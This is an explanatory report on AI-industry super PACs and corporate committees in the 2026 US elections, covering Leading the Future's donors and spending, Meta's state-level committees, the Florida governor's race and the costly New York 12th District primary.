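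Four people gave almost all of the $50.3 million that the main super PAC received in 2025. According to NOTUS (2026), Andreessen, Horowitz and the two Brockmans each contributed $12.5 million. In the first quarter of 2026, the committee raised another $25 million, all from the two investors and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, found in FEC records that the investors and their firm gave a combined $50 million, although several news reports credit each investor with $25 million.

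Other donors gave far less. Ron Conway, a veteran technology investor, gave $500,000 to the network's super PAC supporting Democrats. A company belonging to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data firm Palantir, gave $250,000 to the one supporting Republicans. The network also named the AI search company Perplexity as a donor.

Leading the Future has so few donors that it is vulnerable if one leaves, as the Brockmans did in 2026. The group had said that the couple would give $50 million in all, with the second half due in the first quarter of that year, but the second half never came. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), Brockman told OpenAI staff in a June Slack message that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time," and the public did not find out until The New York Times obtained the message in September. If the $125 million that Leading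 the Future announced for 2025 included the couple's second gift, that total was at least $25 million too high.

### What OpenAI itself did

OpenAI did not fund the network, though some coverage, including Moore's, listed it as a funder. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1, stated that the company had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It described the Brockmans' support as personal and said that OpenAI neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations."

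No filing shows that OpenAI itself gave money to the network. But OpenAI's president was one of the network's largest donors, and the network's main funder, Andreessen Horowitz, owns a stake in OpenAI. Most of the network's money therefore came from donors close to OpenAI, who stood to gain if the network's candidates won.

Many OpenAI employees objected to the donation. They saw it as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Stan. Brockman said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the rival Guardrails Alliance. Lovely (2026) credits the staff with the reversal in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, which draws on internal Slack messages. Brockman's own message to staff supports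 that account, since he said he felt terrible that the super PAC had become such a distraction.

By the fall, Brockman's public position on regulation was hard to reconcile with that of Leading the Future, which he had funded. He had written in 2025 that being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation, and he was one of six technology executives who signed President Trump's voluntary safety agreement, which commits their companies to work with independent auditors. Leading the Future opposed rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development." Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Rozen that industry leaders were paying "lip service to regulation" while funding a super PAC against those who wanted it. Someone who wants a national law with light requirements, which is roughly what the network says it wants, could honestly hold both positions. They are harder to combine with OpenAI's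 newer request for mandatory safety requirements. Brockman's spokesperson declined to comment on the donations.

### Two super PACs and a nonprofit

Leading the Future collects most of the money and passes much of it to its two partner super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Each had received $20 million from Leading the Future by the end of June. The arrangement lets candidates from each party accept help from a committee that has never spent money on the other party's candidates.

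The nonprofit, Build American AI, received $5 million in 2025. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described it as an offshoot that would run issue ads for the industry's legislative agenda while the super PACs worked on elections. It has used social media ads to ask Congress for a national standard in place of state laws. According to doc.surf's *Leading the Future*, Wired found in May 2026 that the nonprofit was also paying TikTok and Instagram influencers $5,000 a video.

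### The model: Fairshake in 2024

Leading the Future copied the method of Fairshake, the super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry built for the 2024 elections. The two groups are linked through Vlasto, who is also a spokesman for Fairshake, and Andreessen Horowitz, which was among Fairshake's largest donors.

Fairshake raised a very large fund and used part of it to attack a few politicians it considered hostile, spending sums that few candidates could match. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a House Democrat who ran for the US Senate in California and lost in the primary. It also spent heavily to unseat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. When Brown lost, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate."

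The groups spent the rest in smaller amounts supporting candidates of both parties who were likely to win anyway. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy. A candidate who is certain to win still appreciates $200,000 of friendly advertising, and the group can add another victory to its record. A super PAC that backs 18 sure winners and loses both of the close races it enters can truthfully advertise a 90% win rate. Fairshake claimed 91% for 2024. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the crypto exchange Coinbase, also endorsed mostly safe candidates. White found that 27 of its 39 endorsed candidates had at least a 90% chance of winning, and that 32 were incumbents.

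The attacks and the easy wins support each other. A member of Congress deciding how to vote on a crypto bill has seen what happened to Brown and knows the same group could spend $10 million against anyone. The group doesn't have to spend anything on that threat until it carries it out. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in 2024 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career."

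Congress then gave the crypto industry much of what it wanted. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that candidates Fairshake had backed later helped pass crypto-friendly rules. The main law was the GENIUS Act, which passed with votes from both parties and which Trump signed in July 2025. It set up a federal system for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar.

It is uncertain how much of this Fairshake caused. Ohio voted for Trump by about 11 points in 2024, so Brown could easily have lost even without crypto spending against him. Trump also supported the stablecoin bill, and his party controlled both chambers. But the strategy depends on what politicians believe about the money, and after 2024 many believed it had ended Brown's career. That belief became harder to hold in November 2026, when Brown won a Senate seat despite $64 million in crypto spending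 against him.

The same method was poorly suited to AI. Few voters had strong opinions about stablecoins, so a member of Congress who sided with the crypto industry lost little. Public First's Brad Carson told NOTUS early in 2026 that AI was a technology "everyone has a view on" and that "you can't just hope to co-opt a complacent public". Carson had an interest in saying so, but later events mostly supported his claim. Fairshake had also faced no rival of similar size in 2024, whereas any candidate whom Leading the Future attacked over AI safety could hope for help from Public First.

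### The primaries

The network began by announcing that it would oppose Alex Bores in New York and support Chris Gober, a lawyer for Elon Musk who was running for an open House seat in Texas. Gober fit the network's preference for safe winners because the retiring member, Michael McCaul, was a Republican. Gober's website also promised "smart investments in American AI infrastructure."

In the March primaries, the network spent a combined $1.4 million on Gober and three other Texas Republicans: Jessica Steinmann, Jace Yarbrough and Tom Sell. Fox News reported that all four won or reached a runoff. In North Carolina, the network spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout in a crowded Republican primary.

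Leading the Future had its first setback two weeks later, in Illinois. Think Big spent more than $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former Democratic congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013 and was running to return to the House. Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million against Jackson, who lost to Donna Miller, a county commissioner. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) called the night an early setback for both industries. Crypto fared worse, as Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who still won the Democratic nomination for the Senate. Melissa Bean, another former member of Congress, won a House primary with more than $1 million from Leading the Future's network.

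Jackson and Bean received similar sums from the same group in the same state on the same day. Jackson had a fraud conviction, and a well-funded opponent of the network worked against his campaign, while Bean had neither disadvantage. The result reflects the differences between the two candidates more than the effect of $1 million.

In April the network pledged $1.5 million to support three Republican primary candidates: Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa. Trump had already endorsed Flint and McGowan. Fox News described the three districts as reliably Republican, so the primary winners could expect to go to Congress. The investment looked cheap because a candidate the network helped early may hold a safe seat and vote on AI laws for decades.

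The network's largest single effort was against Bores, who lost. It spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, about a third of the $24.7 million it had spent on all federal races by July.

The table shows the main races for which both a spending figure and a result are available. The figures come from White, Stan, Fox News and the Illinois reporting above.

| Candidate and race | Network's spending | Result |
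|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (D), New York 12th | More than $8.1 million against | Lost the primary |
| Darline Graham (R), South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for, depending on the count | Lost in November |
| Gober, Steinmann, Yarbrough and Sell (R), Texas | $1.4 million for, combined | Won or reached a runoff in March |
| Melissa Bean (D), Illinois 8th | More than $1 million for | Won the primary |
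| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D), Illinois 2nd | More than $1 million for | Lost the primary |
| Aaron Flint (R), Montana 1st | $590,428 for | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Laurie Buckhout (R), North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for | Won the primary, lost in November |

Flint and Buckhout, like several of Public First's Republicans, won nominations that came to nothing in November.

### The retreat in the fall

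At the end of June the main super PAC still had $31.5 million. Its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that the money would let it "continue building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions." A large fall campaign seemed likely.

By October 26, eight days before the election, Leading the Future's network had spent $7.4 million on general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). Only 31% of that went to competitive races, and all of that 31% went to Graham's Senate race in South Carolina. The network's general-election spending ultimately totaled about $10 million.

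Rozen counted at least 48 House and Senate races in which the network helped candidates across the whole cycle. In the fall, it backed Andy Barr, a Senate candidate in Kentucky who had said he would support a federal law blocking state AI rules. It also backed Julia Letlow, running for the Senate in Louisiana, and Amanda McKinney, running for the House in Washington state, among others. Letlow and McKinney both said on their websites that they opposed "heavy-handed" regulation of AI.

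Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." On this view, the network stayed out of close races because its support might have hurt the candidates it favored. The timing fits this explanation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

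The network had always planned to back likely winners, though, and by the fall most of them were in safe seats. It also had less reason than a party committee to care which party won the House, since it had allies in both. Public First held back too, although its message was popular. It spent nothing on general-election races until a few days before October 26 and had spent $1.1 million by that morning. Public anger at the industry therefore cannot be the whole explanation. A Public First spokesperson's explanation was that Leading the Future's "biggest backers are walking away," but the Brockmans are the only large donors known to have stopped giving.

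The network reported $34 million in cash in its last filing before the vote and had just over $20 million afterward. The drop is several times the last-minute spending on federal races. Some of the money may have gone to state races or the nonprofit, or the two figures may cover different committees. The remaining money can be spent in 2028. It can also influence politicians before then, since Fairshake's method relies on opponents expecting a group to spend. That threat is weaker than it was in January because several of the network's candidates have lost.

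### Two companies in Delaware

Think Big and American Mission paid most of the money they spent to two little-known companies. Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint about the payments with the FEC on May 5, 2026. According to its *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Think Big had paid 96.8% of its disbursements, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission had paid 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began buying ads. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that both companies gave mail centers as their official addresses.

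The super PACs reported buying a wide range of services from these companies, including ad production and consulting. A company a few weeks old with no public presence is unlikely to do all of that itself, so the center concluded that Lantern and Summit Ridge were passing the money on to established firms that the super PACs should have named in their reports.

Whether this is illegal depends on whether the two companies are genuine vendors or shell companies. A committee that hires an advertising agency normally reports its payment to the agency and does not have to list the agency's own payments to, for example, a camera crew or printer. Campaign Legal Center argues that this does not cover a shell company that exists only so the committee can avoid naming the real suppliers. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) said that neither company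 appeared to be a genuine vendor operating "at arm's length" from the super PAC it served.

Leading the Future said in a statement to Wired that its tactics are legal. It did not answer the Intercept's questions in October. Nobody has yet publicly shown who owns the companies or which firms they paid, so the complaint rests on strong circumstantial evidence.

The payments continued after the complaint. By late October, American Mission had paid Summit Ridge $17.4 million and Think Big had paid Lantern $21.3 million, for a total of $38.7 million, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. The total in May was about $10.5 million.

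The center suggests two motives. Advertising and polling firms may not want the public to know that they work against AI regulation. Most of them also work for only one party, and could lose clients if they appeared in the records of a network that helps both. Neither motive is sinister, and the arrangement did not hide the donors or the candidates. But because the filings list Lantern and Summit Ridge in place of the vendors, nobody outside the network can check whether a candidate and a super PAC are paying the same firm, which is a common way to detect illegal coordination.

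The FEC seems unlikely to impose a penalty soon because it lacks a quorum and has a backlog of older cases. Commissioners also declined to pursue a similar complaint by the Campaign Legal Center, which accused Trump's 2020 campaign of hiding about $750 million in payments behind two firms. The center then sued the FEC (Campaign Legal Center, 2022).

### Innovation Council Action and other groups

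Innovation Council Action, the nonprofit that David Sacks backs, entered the campaign in spring 2026. Its pledge of about $100 million matched what Leading the Future had announced at its launch. Leading the Future judges candidates by whether they support a national AI framework, and it helps Democrats who do. Innovation Council Action planned to score lawmakers on how far they support Trump's AI agenda, according to Axios, and few Democrats could expect to score well.

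The Next Web reported that the group's donors included the Winklevoss twins, who founded a crypto exchange, and people connected to Musk's company xAI. As a nonprofit, the group does not have to confirm this.

There is no public sign that the group spent close to $100 million on the midterms. White's election-night account of the competitive races does not mention it, though the account includes AI spending as small as $81,000. The group may have run issue ads, worked in safe seats, or kept its money for later. A pledge can be useful even if the money is never spent or does not exist, because a lawmaker who expects a low score still has to take $100 million seriously.

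The conservative Alliance for a Better Future was more visible. It spent about $2 million on four Republican Senate candidates, all of whom lost: Mike Rogers in Michigan, Susan Collins in Maine, Ashley Hinson in Iowa and Roger Marshall in Kansas. One of its ads promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit."

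## Why did Meta and others put money into state elections?

By February 2026 Meta had put $65 million into committees meant to help candidates for state office, and over the summer it took $25 million back. Leading the Future and Public First spent mostly on congressional races, but they also spent on a few state races. In the race for governor of Florida, both promoted Byron Donalds, a Republican, who won.

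### Why a company would aim at the states

Most of the binding AI laws in force came from states, and Congress had twice failed to override them, so companies that disliked those laws had reason to care who won state elections. When Meta announced its national committee, it told CIO Dive that the growing number of state AI laws could hold back innovation. Brian Rice, Meta's vice president for public policy, called state lawmakers "uniquely positioned to ensure that America remains a global technology leader."

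In a state capitol, one well-placed official can stop a bill. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, is a rare Republican who wanted stricter AI rules, and he proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" to a legislature his own party controlled. The House speaker, Daniel Perez, blocked it because he preferred President Trump's plan for a single national policy, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump-endorsed Byron Donalds splits with the president on AI policy* (2026). The industry therefore avoided those rules in Florida that year, as it would have avoided state AI rules everywhere under federal preemption.

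State legislative races are also cheap. The States Project, a Democratic-aligned group that funds them, raised $100 million for 21 states in 2026 and called the amount unprecedented for such races. That is an average of less than $5 million per state, while the two AI networks put a combined $23 million into one House primary in New York.

### Meta's committees

Meta started in its home state, where it launched the committee Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California in August 2025 and gave it $20 million. The committee spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor, according to New York Times reporting relayed in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). Anthropic employees had given Becerra about $470,000, although Anthropic and Meta disagree about AI regulation.

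The American Technology Excellence Project followed on September 23, 2025, and covered the rest of the country. Meta put $45 million into it. *Meta Launches Super PAC to Influence AI Regulation* (Bowden, 2025) reported that the super PAC would defend American technology companies and promote parents' control over how children use AI apps. Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, runs it with Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, and they planned to support candidates from both parties, according to MediaPost's *Meta Launches National Super PAC To Fight AI Regulation*.

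Two smaller Meta committees, one for each party, appeared in early 2026. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) still described only two Meta committees on February 2. Three weeks later, Meta gave $1.37 million to Forge the Future, which supports Republicans and worked in Texas. By March 5, Making Our Tomorrow, which supports Democrats, was paying for mailers and digital ads in four Illinois races. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker that lists both committees' activity, put Meta's total at $1.9 million as of June 22, which leaves roughly $500,000 for Illinois after the Texas gift. The tracker combines the four Illinois races and lists the Texas money only as a gift to the committee, so neither sum can be matched with candidates who won or lost.

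Meta also shared a fifth committee, California Leads, with Google. In January the two companies planned a $10 million fund for legislative races, and by November it had spent $17 million.

| Committee | Started | Money | Where, and for whom | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta California | August 2025 | $20 million in, $3 million refunded | California; $1.2 million for Becerra | Becerra reached the November ballot |
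| American Technology Excellence Project | September 2025 | $45 million in, $22 million refunded | Other states; both parties | No list of candidates |
| Forge the Future | By February 23, 2026 | $1.37 million in | Texas; Republicans | No list of candidates |
| Making Our Tomorrow | By March 5, 2026 | About $500,000 spent | Illinois, four races; Democrats | No list of candidates |
| California Leads (with Google) | By January 2026 | $17 million spent | California legislature; moderate Democrats | Almost all its favored candidates won |

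### How much of the $65 million did Meta spend?

The first two committees' $45 million and $20 million already add up to $65 million, so the money for the two party committees probably came out of that total. After the refunds, Meta's own committees could have spent at most $40 million.

The spending that can be traced is much lower, at about $3 million across Texas, Illinois and the California governor's race. Even if Meta had paid for all of California Leads, the total would be about $20 million, less than a third of the announced sum. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* reports a similar total from the Tech Oversight Project, which found that more than $20 million in AI money had reached state races by August, mostly from Meta and Google.

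Some spending is surely missing. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* calls Meta's two largest committees "dormant", but it draws only on federal, Texas and Illinois filings, so it would miss anything they spent in California. The Tech Oversight Project also found AI money in Alabama, Georgia, Ohio and South Dakota.

Meta has not explained the refunds, which its committees paid in July and August. A spokesperson called them "adjustments" and declined to say more. Meta may have decided that there were fewer races left to influence, since the primaries in Texas, Illinois and California were over by July and in safe seats those had usually settled who would hold office. It may also have worried that its support had become a liability for candidates. The timing fits both explanations.

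### One company, two parties

Meta's arrangement looks familiar to voters because Leading the Future also has a super PAC for each party. A Texas Republican who gets a mailer from Forge the Future sees a group that helps only Republicans, and neither party committee has Meta in its name. Leading the Future, however, depends on several rich donors, and when the Brockmans held back their second gift, the others had to make up the money or do without it. Meta could pick the states, set up a committee for each party and withdraw $25 million without persuading anyone outside the company. But opponents of a candidate Meta supports can name one well-known company as the source of the money, which is harder to do with a network of donors.

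Meta's connected PAC gives on a much smaller scale. Like AnthroPAC, it passes on employees' gifts in small amounts to both parties. According to contributions.fyi, it gave $663,200 to 148 current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026, with 46% going to Democrats and 52% to Republicans. Pete Aguilar of California received the most, $15,000. Meta's one gift to Forge the Future was twice the PAC's total for all 148 members.

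The super PACs also spend corporate funds, which ultimately belong to shareholders. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, called this approach "a real experiment" and told WYSU that Silicon Valley's political money used to come mainly from executives' personal donations and corporate PACs.

### The California legislature

The state spending was most successful in California. California Leads and another new committee, Grow California, spent a combined $41 million backing moderate Democrats against more progressive ones. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that this was 30% of all independent spending on the state's legislative races in a record year. At least nine business-backed Democrats won seats.

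The race in Assembly District 67, in Orange and Los Angeles counties, shows how the money could affect an election. Ada Briceño, a labor leader, had endorsements from the state Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders. Her campaign's polling in April showed her well ahead of her closest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido, a city council member in Cerritos. Over the next eight weeks, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido. Most of it came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Two local cardrooms spent $500,000 to help Briceño. Pulido advanced from the primary and won the seat in November.

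Briceño blames the money, and there is good reason to think it mattered. Few voters know much about state assembly candidates, and the spending was about 18 times what the cardrooms spent in response. But the evidence for the early lead comes from a campaign's own poll, and Pulido might have closed the gap anyway.

The result is harder to call a victory for light AI regulation. Airbnb has its own concerns in Sacramento, and the contests mostly set business-backed moderates against candidates with union support. Larsen, a main funder of Grow California, was on the same side as Meta in that state. But in New York he paid for a super PAC that supported Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future spent money to defeat.

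### Leading the Future's state candidates

Leading the Future wants AI policy made in Washington, yet by August it had endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures in eight states. Its co-leader Zac Moffatt said that states "play a critical role in getting this right." Supporting state candidates can be consistent with the group's objection to state-by-state rules because, until Congress acts, a state legislator who votes against an AI bill is as useful to the network as a member of Congress who votes for preemption.

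The group also spent $800,000 supporting Ty Masterson, the president of the Kansas Senate, who won the Republican primary for governor in August. Its largest state commitment was in Florida.

### Why both networks promoted Byron Donalds

DeSantis could not run again, so Florida's next governor would decide whether to revive the AI Bill of Rights. Donalds, a congressman from the state's southwest coast, had Trump's endorsement and a large lead in the polls. In February, Leading the Future pledged about $5 million to help him. This was the group's first state race, according to NBC News' *Super PAC backed by AI titans pledges $5 million*, and part of the money was for promoting AI's benefits to the public. Moffatt praised Donalds for understanding the technology's economic promise. The legislature was still considering the DeSantis bills, so the pledge also showed Florida Republicans that the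 bills' opponents had money to spend.

Donalds then moved toward supporting state regulation of AI. On June 1 he said in Miami that he had "a slight disagreement" with Trump and that states needed to lead on AI rules. He wanted Florida to protect people's names, images and likenesses from AI imitation, and promised to revisit the AI Bill of Rights in 2027. About six weeks later, Public First Action began running an ad that praised him for "standing with Florida and against Washington" to protect children from AI. Chris Stewart, who leads the network's Republican super PAC, said Donalds had been "unequivocal" that states should have a role.

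Donalds had been less clear than that. Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026) reported that he had endorsed a light federal standard, Leading the Future's main demand, in private conversations and questionnaires. His wife, the conservative activist Erika Donalds, said on television in August that Washington should "get out of the way" of AI companies. These statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a politician can want a national standard eventually and state rules until it arrives. Public First says much the same. But the statements allowed each network to claim him as an ally.

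The order of events suggests that the two groups were paying for different things. Leading the Future committed its money before Donalds took a public position on state rules, when his main attraction was that he was friendly to business and likely to win. It kept supporting him after he rejected its central argument in the Miami speech, which is easier to explain as an investment in access to the next governor than as a reward for his views on preemption. Public First's money followed a specific public statement, so it looks more like a reward, though the group also wanted to offset its rival's influence. Bela Sullivan of the watchdog group Issue One said the two networks agree that "money gets you in the room."

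Donalds benefited from being vague, and both networks advertised for him. Bores, who took a clear position in New York, faced more than $8 million in attacks. Donalds's spokesperson said he "answers to no one but the people of Florida."

Each side had spent more than $2 million on ads by mid-August, according to the analytics firm AdImpact. The Miami Herald reported in June that Donalds had received at least $5 million from Leading the Future, but that figure is probably the amount pledged in February.

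Donalds won the primary on August 18 and the general election on November 3. He led the Democrat, David Jolly, by 50.1% to 48.7% when the Associated Press called the race (Cameron and Commander, 2026, *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor*). Trump had carried the state by 13 points two years earlier. AI money is unlikely to have made the difference, even in a race that close. Donalds raised over $150 million more than Jolly (Payne, 2026, *Florida stays red*), and Leading the Future's whole pledge would equal about 3% of that advantage.

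### What state records reveal

No national total for AI money in state races is as reliable as the $79 million figure for Congress, because state races have no equivalent of the FEC's single database. Each state has its own agency, forms and deadlines, and some committees report their spending only in bulk.

Florida limits contributions to a candidate's campaign, but political committees there can take any amount and spend it on ads for the candidate. Leading the Future used a committee called American Mission Florida, which registered in February with a Staples store in Tallahassee as its address. Its chair was Bill Furst, the property appraiser of Sarasota County, who had no known ties to the AI industry. In WUSF's *Sarasota’s property appraiser is moving millions from AI moguls* (2026), the political scientist Aubrey Jewett compared the way Florida committees pass money among themselves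 to "political money laundering."

In this case the money was easy to trace. American Mission Florida's only income by April was $3 million from Leading the Future, and $2 million of it had gone into ads for Donalds. Leading the Future's donors appear in FEC filings, so a reporter with both sets of records could link a Florida television ad to Marc Andreessen in two steps.

The same reporter could not do this for Public First's ad, because it came from a nonprofit that does not name its donors. Leading the Future helped state legislators through issue ads run by its own nonprofit, Build American AI. Those ads appear in no state committee's filings, so the amounts are unknown. In California, however, reporters could trace most of the $9.2 million in a single assembly race to four named donors. The public could learn less when money passed through a nonprofit, and this mattered more than whether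 the race was state or federal.

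## What happened when both sides fought over New York's 12th District?

Micah Lasher won the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District on June 23, 2026, with 38.9% of the vote. Alex Bores, the state legislator whom Leading the Future had set out to defeat, came second with 34.9%. AI and technology groups spent about $28 million on the race, most of it in support of Bores. Both candidates had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's frontier safety law, so Lasher's views on AI were close to Bores's.

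### An open seat in Manhattan

The district covers central Manhattan, where Democrats outnumber Republicans by more than six to one, according to *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026). Representative Jerry Nadler announced in September 2025 that he would retire after more than three decades in Congress. The Democratic primary in effect chose his successor. Micah Lasher won it, and then won the seat in November.

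Four candidates led the field for most of the campaign. Bores represented the Upper East Side in the state Assembly, and Lasher the Upper West Side. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy, had a large following on social media. George Conway was a former Republican lawyer who had become a prominent critic of President Trump.

Bores entered the race in October 2025, and within weeks Leading the Future named him its first target. It did not target Lasher, although he had co-sponsored Bores's AI law. That suggests the group cared less about keeping a supporter of AI regulation out of Congress than about making an example of the law's best-known author.

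### The Palantir ads

Think Big, Leading the Future's super PAC for Democrats, began in December with an ad against the RAISE Act. Bores did not expect many more ads like it, because polls showed that the public wanted AI safety rules. "I'm sure they won't come after me on AI," he said in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). He was mostly right, and the second ad, six weeks later, was about his old job.

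Bores had worked for Palantir, which sells data analysis software to government agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), from 2014 to 2019. The ad said he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE." In a Manhattan primary during Trump's second term, a link to ICE was likely to hurt a Democrat far more than a link to AI regulation.

Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the claims "false and defamatory," but City & State (2026) reported that the super PAC did not back down. Bores said he had left Palantir because it renewed its ICE contract. Bloomberg News later reported conflicting accounts of his departure, which he disputed. The attack was awkward for Leading the Future because one of its donors, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir.

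Another ad against Bores, quoted by News Times (2026), included the line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" The line implies that somebody should be shaping AI safety. By then the campaign against Bores had stopped disputing his most popular position and was attacking only his fitness to carry it out.

### The groups that came to help Bores

Public First's super PAC for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, joined the race in February. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that the group would start with $450,000. Its ads gave the RAISE Act as the reason to vote for Bores and said he had written it to "hold big tech accountable."

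Two other super PACs existed mainly to help him. Dream NYC started in December 2025 with $50,000 from an Anthropic researcher, who gave another $240,000 in February. Its other main backer was an OpenAI employee who also worked on AI safety. You Can Push Back belonged to the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, who pledged $3.5 million. Larsen is an investor in Anthropic (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Guardrails Alliance added $285,000 in the last week.

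Employees of the companies on the other side also gave to Bores. By early June, Transformer had counted $57,500 from OpenAI staff, $73,800 from Google staff and $16,250 from Meta staff.

All this help gave Bores's opponents something to attack. Fortune (2026) reported that at a June 4 debate, Lasher accused him of telling voters only "half the story" by complaining about one AI company while Anthropic and a crypto billionaire paid to elect him. Lasher put Anthropic's spending at a million dollars. Jobs and Democracy had already spent about three times that, although Anthropic had barred its own gifts from being used in elections.

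Schlossberg accused Bores of benefiting from fake accounts. Politico then found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in support of Bores. Evidence pointed to You Can Push Back, which declined to comment. *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026) relays that investigation and adds that the Bores campaign had never planned to make AI safety central to the race. The super PACs on both sides made it central, and the law barred Bores from asking the groups supporting him to talk about something else.

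### How much each side spent

Leading the Future outspent Bores's supporters until the spring, but they had spent more than twice as much as it had by the vote.

| Date | For Bores | Against Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | No figure | About $446,000 | City & State |
| February 19 | $450,000, Jobs and Democracy only | $1.1 million | Bloomberg Government |
| Early March | $602,208 | $1.95 million | Transformer |
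| Early June | $5.5 million | $4.17 million | Transformer |
| June 17 | More than $10 million, without Larsen's group | $7.6 million | Brown and colleagues |
| June 23 | $19.4 million | $8.15 million | Nguyen, from Transformer's data |

Much of the money for Bores came late. A filing with the FEC (2026) put Jobs and Democracy's total for the race at $3.9 million on June 9. Its final total was about $15 million, so it reported roughly $11 million in the last two weeks, when some people had already voted.

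The published totals for Bores differ mainly because they include different groups. The $15 million figure includes only Jobs and Democracy. Adding $3.3 million from You Can Push Back and $285,000 from Guardrails Alliance gives $18.6 million, or "nearly $19 million." Adding at least $1.7 million from Dream NYC brings the total to about $20.3 million. The $19.4 million in the table is lower, probably because some reports arrived after election day.

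Just before the vote, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* gave a different $15 million figure, for combined spending on both sides by groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. WYSU later put that total at more than $23 million, which matches $15 million from Jobs and Democracy plus $8.15 million from Think Big.

Another figure for the two main networks, $21.3 million, would leave only about $13 million for Jobs and Democracy. Repeated entries may explain the gap. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists four digital ad purchases of $294,142 on June 15 and five of $114,285 the next day. If every identical same-day entry after the first is a duplicate, the committee's total falls by about $2.1 million. But a campaign can also buy equal amounts of advertising from several companies. According to Transformer, the committee reported $20.07 million in total spending by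 the end of September, which is enough to include the full $15 million, so the higher figure is more likely to be right.

Bores said on election night that his opponents had spent over $10 million. That was the amount his campaign said Leading the Future had pledged, but Think Big's reported spending was $8.15 million.

The largest outside spender apart from the AI groups was Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, who once employed Lasher. Bloomberg gave $10 million to Stand For New York, a super PAC supporting Lasher, and West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* describes him as the PAC's only funder. Campbell and Wuthmann put total outside spending at more than $39 million. Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* cites AdImpact data ranking the race as the second most expensive House primary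 on record.

Outside support for the two leading candidates was close to even once Bloomberg's money is counted. Bores had about $20 million, while Lasher benefited from roughly $18 million, including both Bloomberg's money and the spending on attacks against Bores.

### The polls and the result

In late February, the two AI networks polled the district within days of each other. Public First's poll put Bores first with 20%, while Leading the Future's put him at 11%, far behind Schlossberg. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* compared the two polls and concluded that the effect of the ads was still very unclear. Each network had a reason to publish a poll that made its own work look effective.

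| Poll (2026) | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman, February 4–9 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% | 33% |
| Schoen Cooperman for Leading the Future, February 22–25 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | 36% |
| Public Policy Polling for Public First, February 26–27 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
| GQR for Conway, February 25–March 2 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% | 33% |
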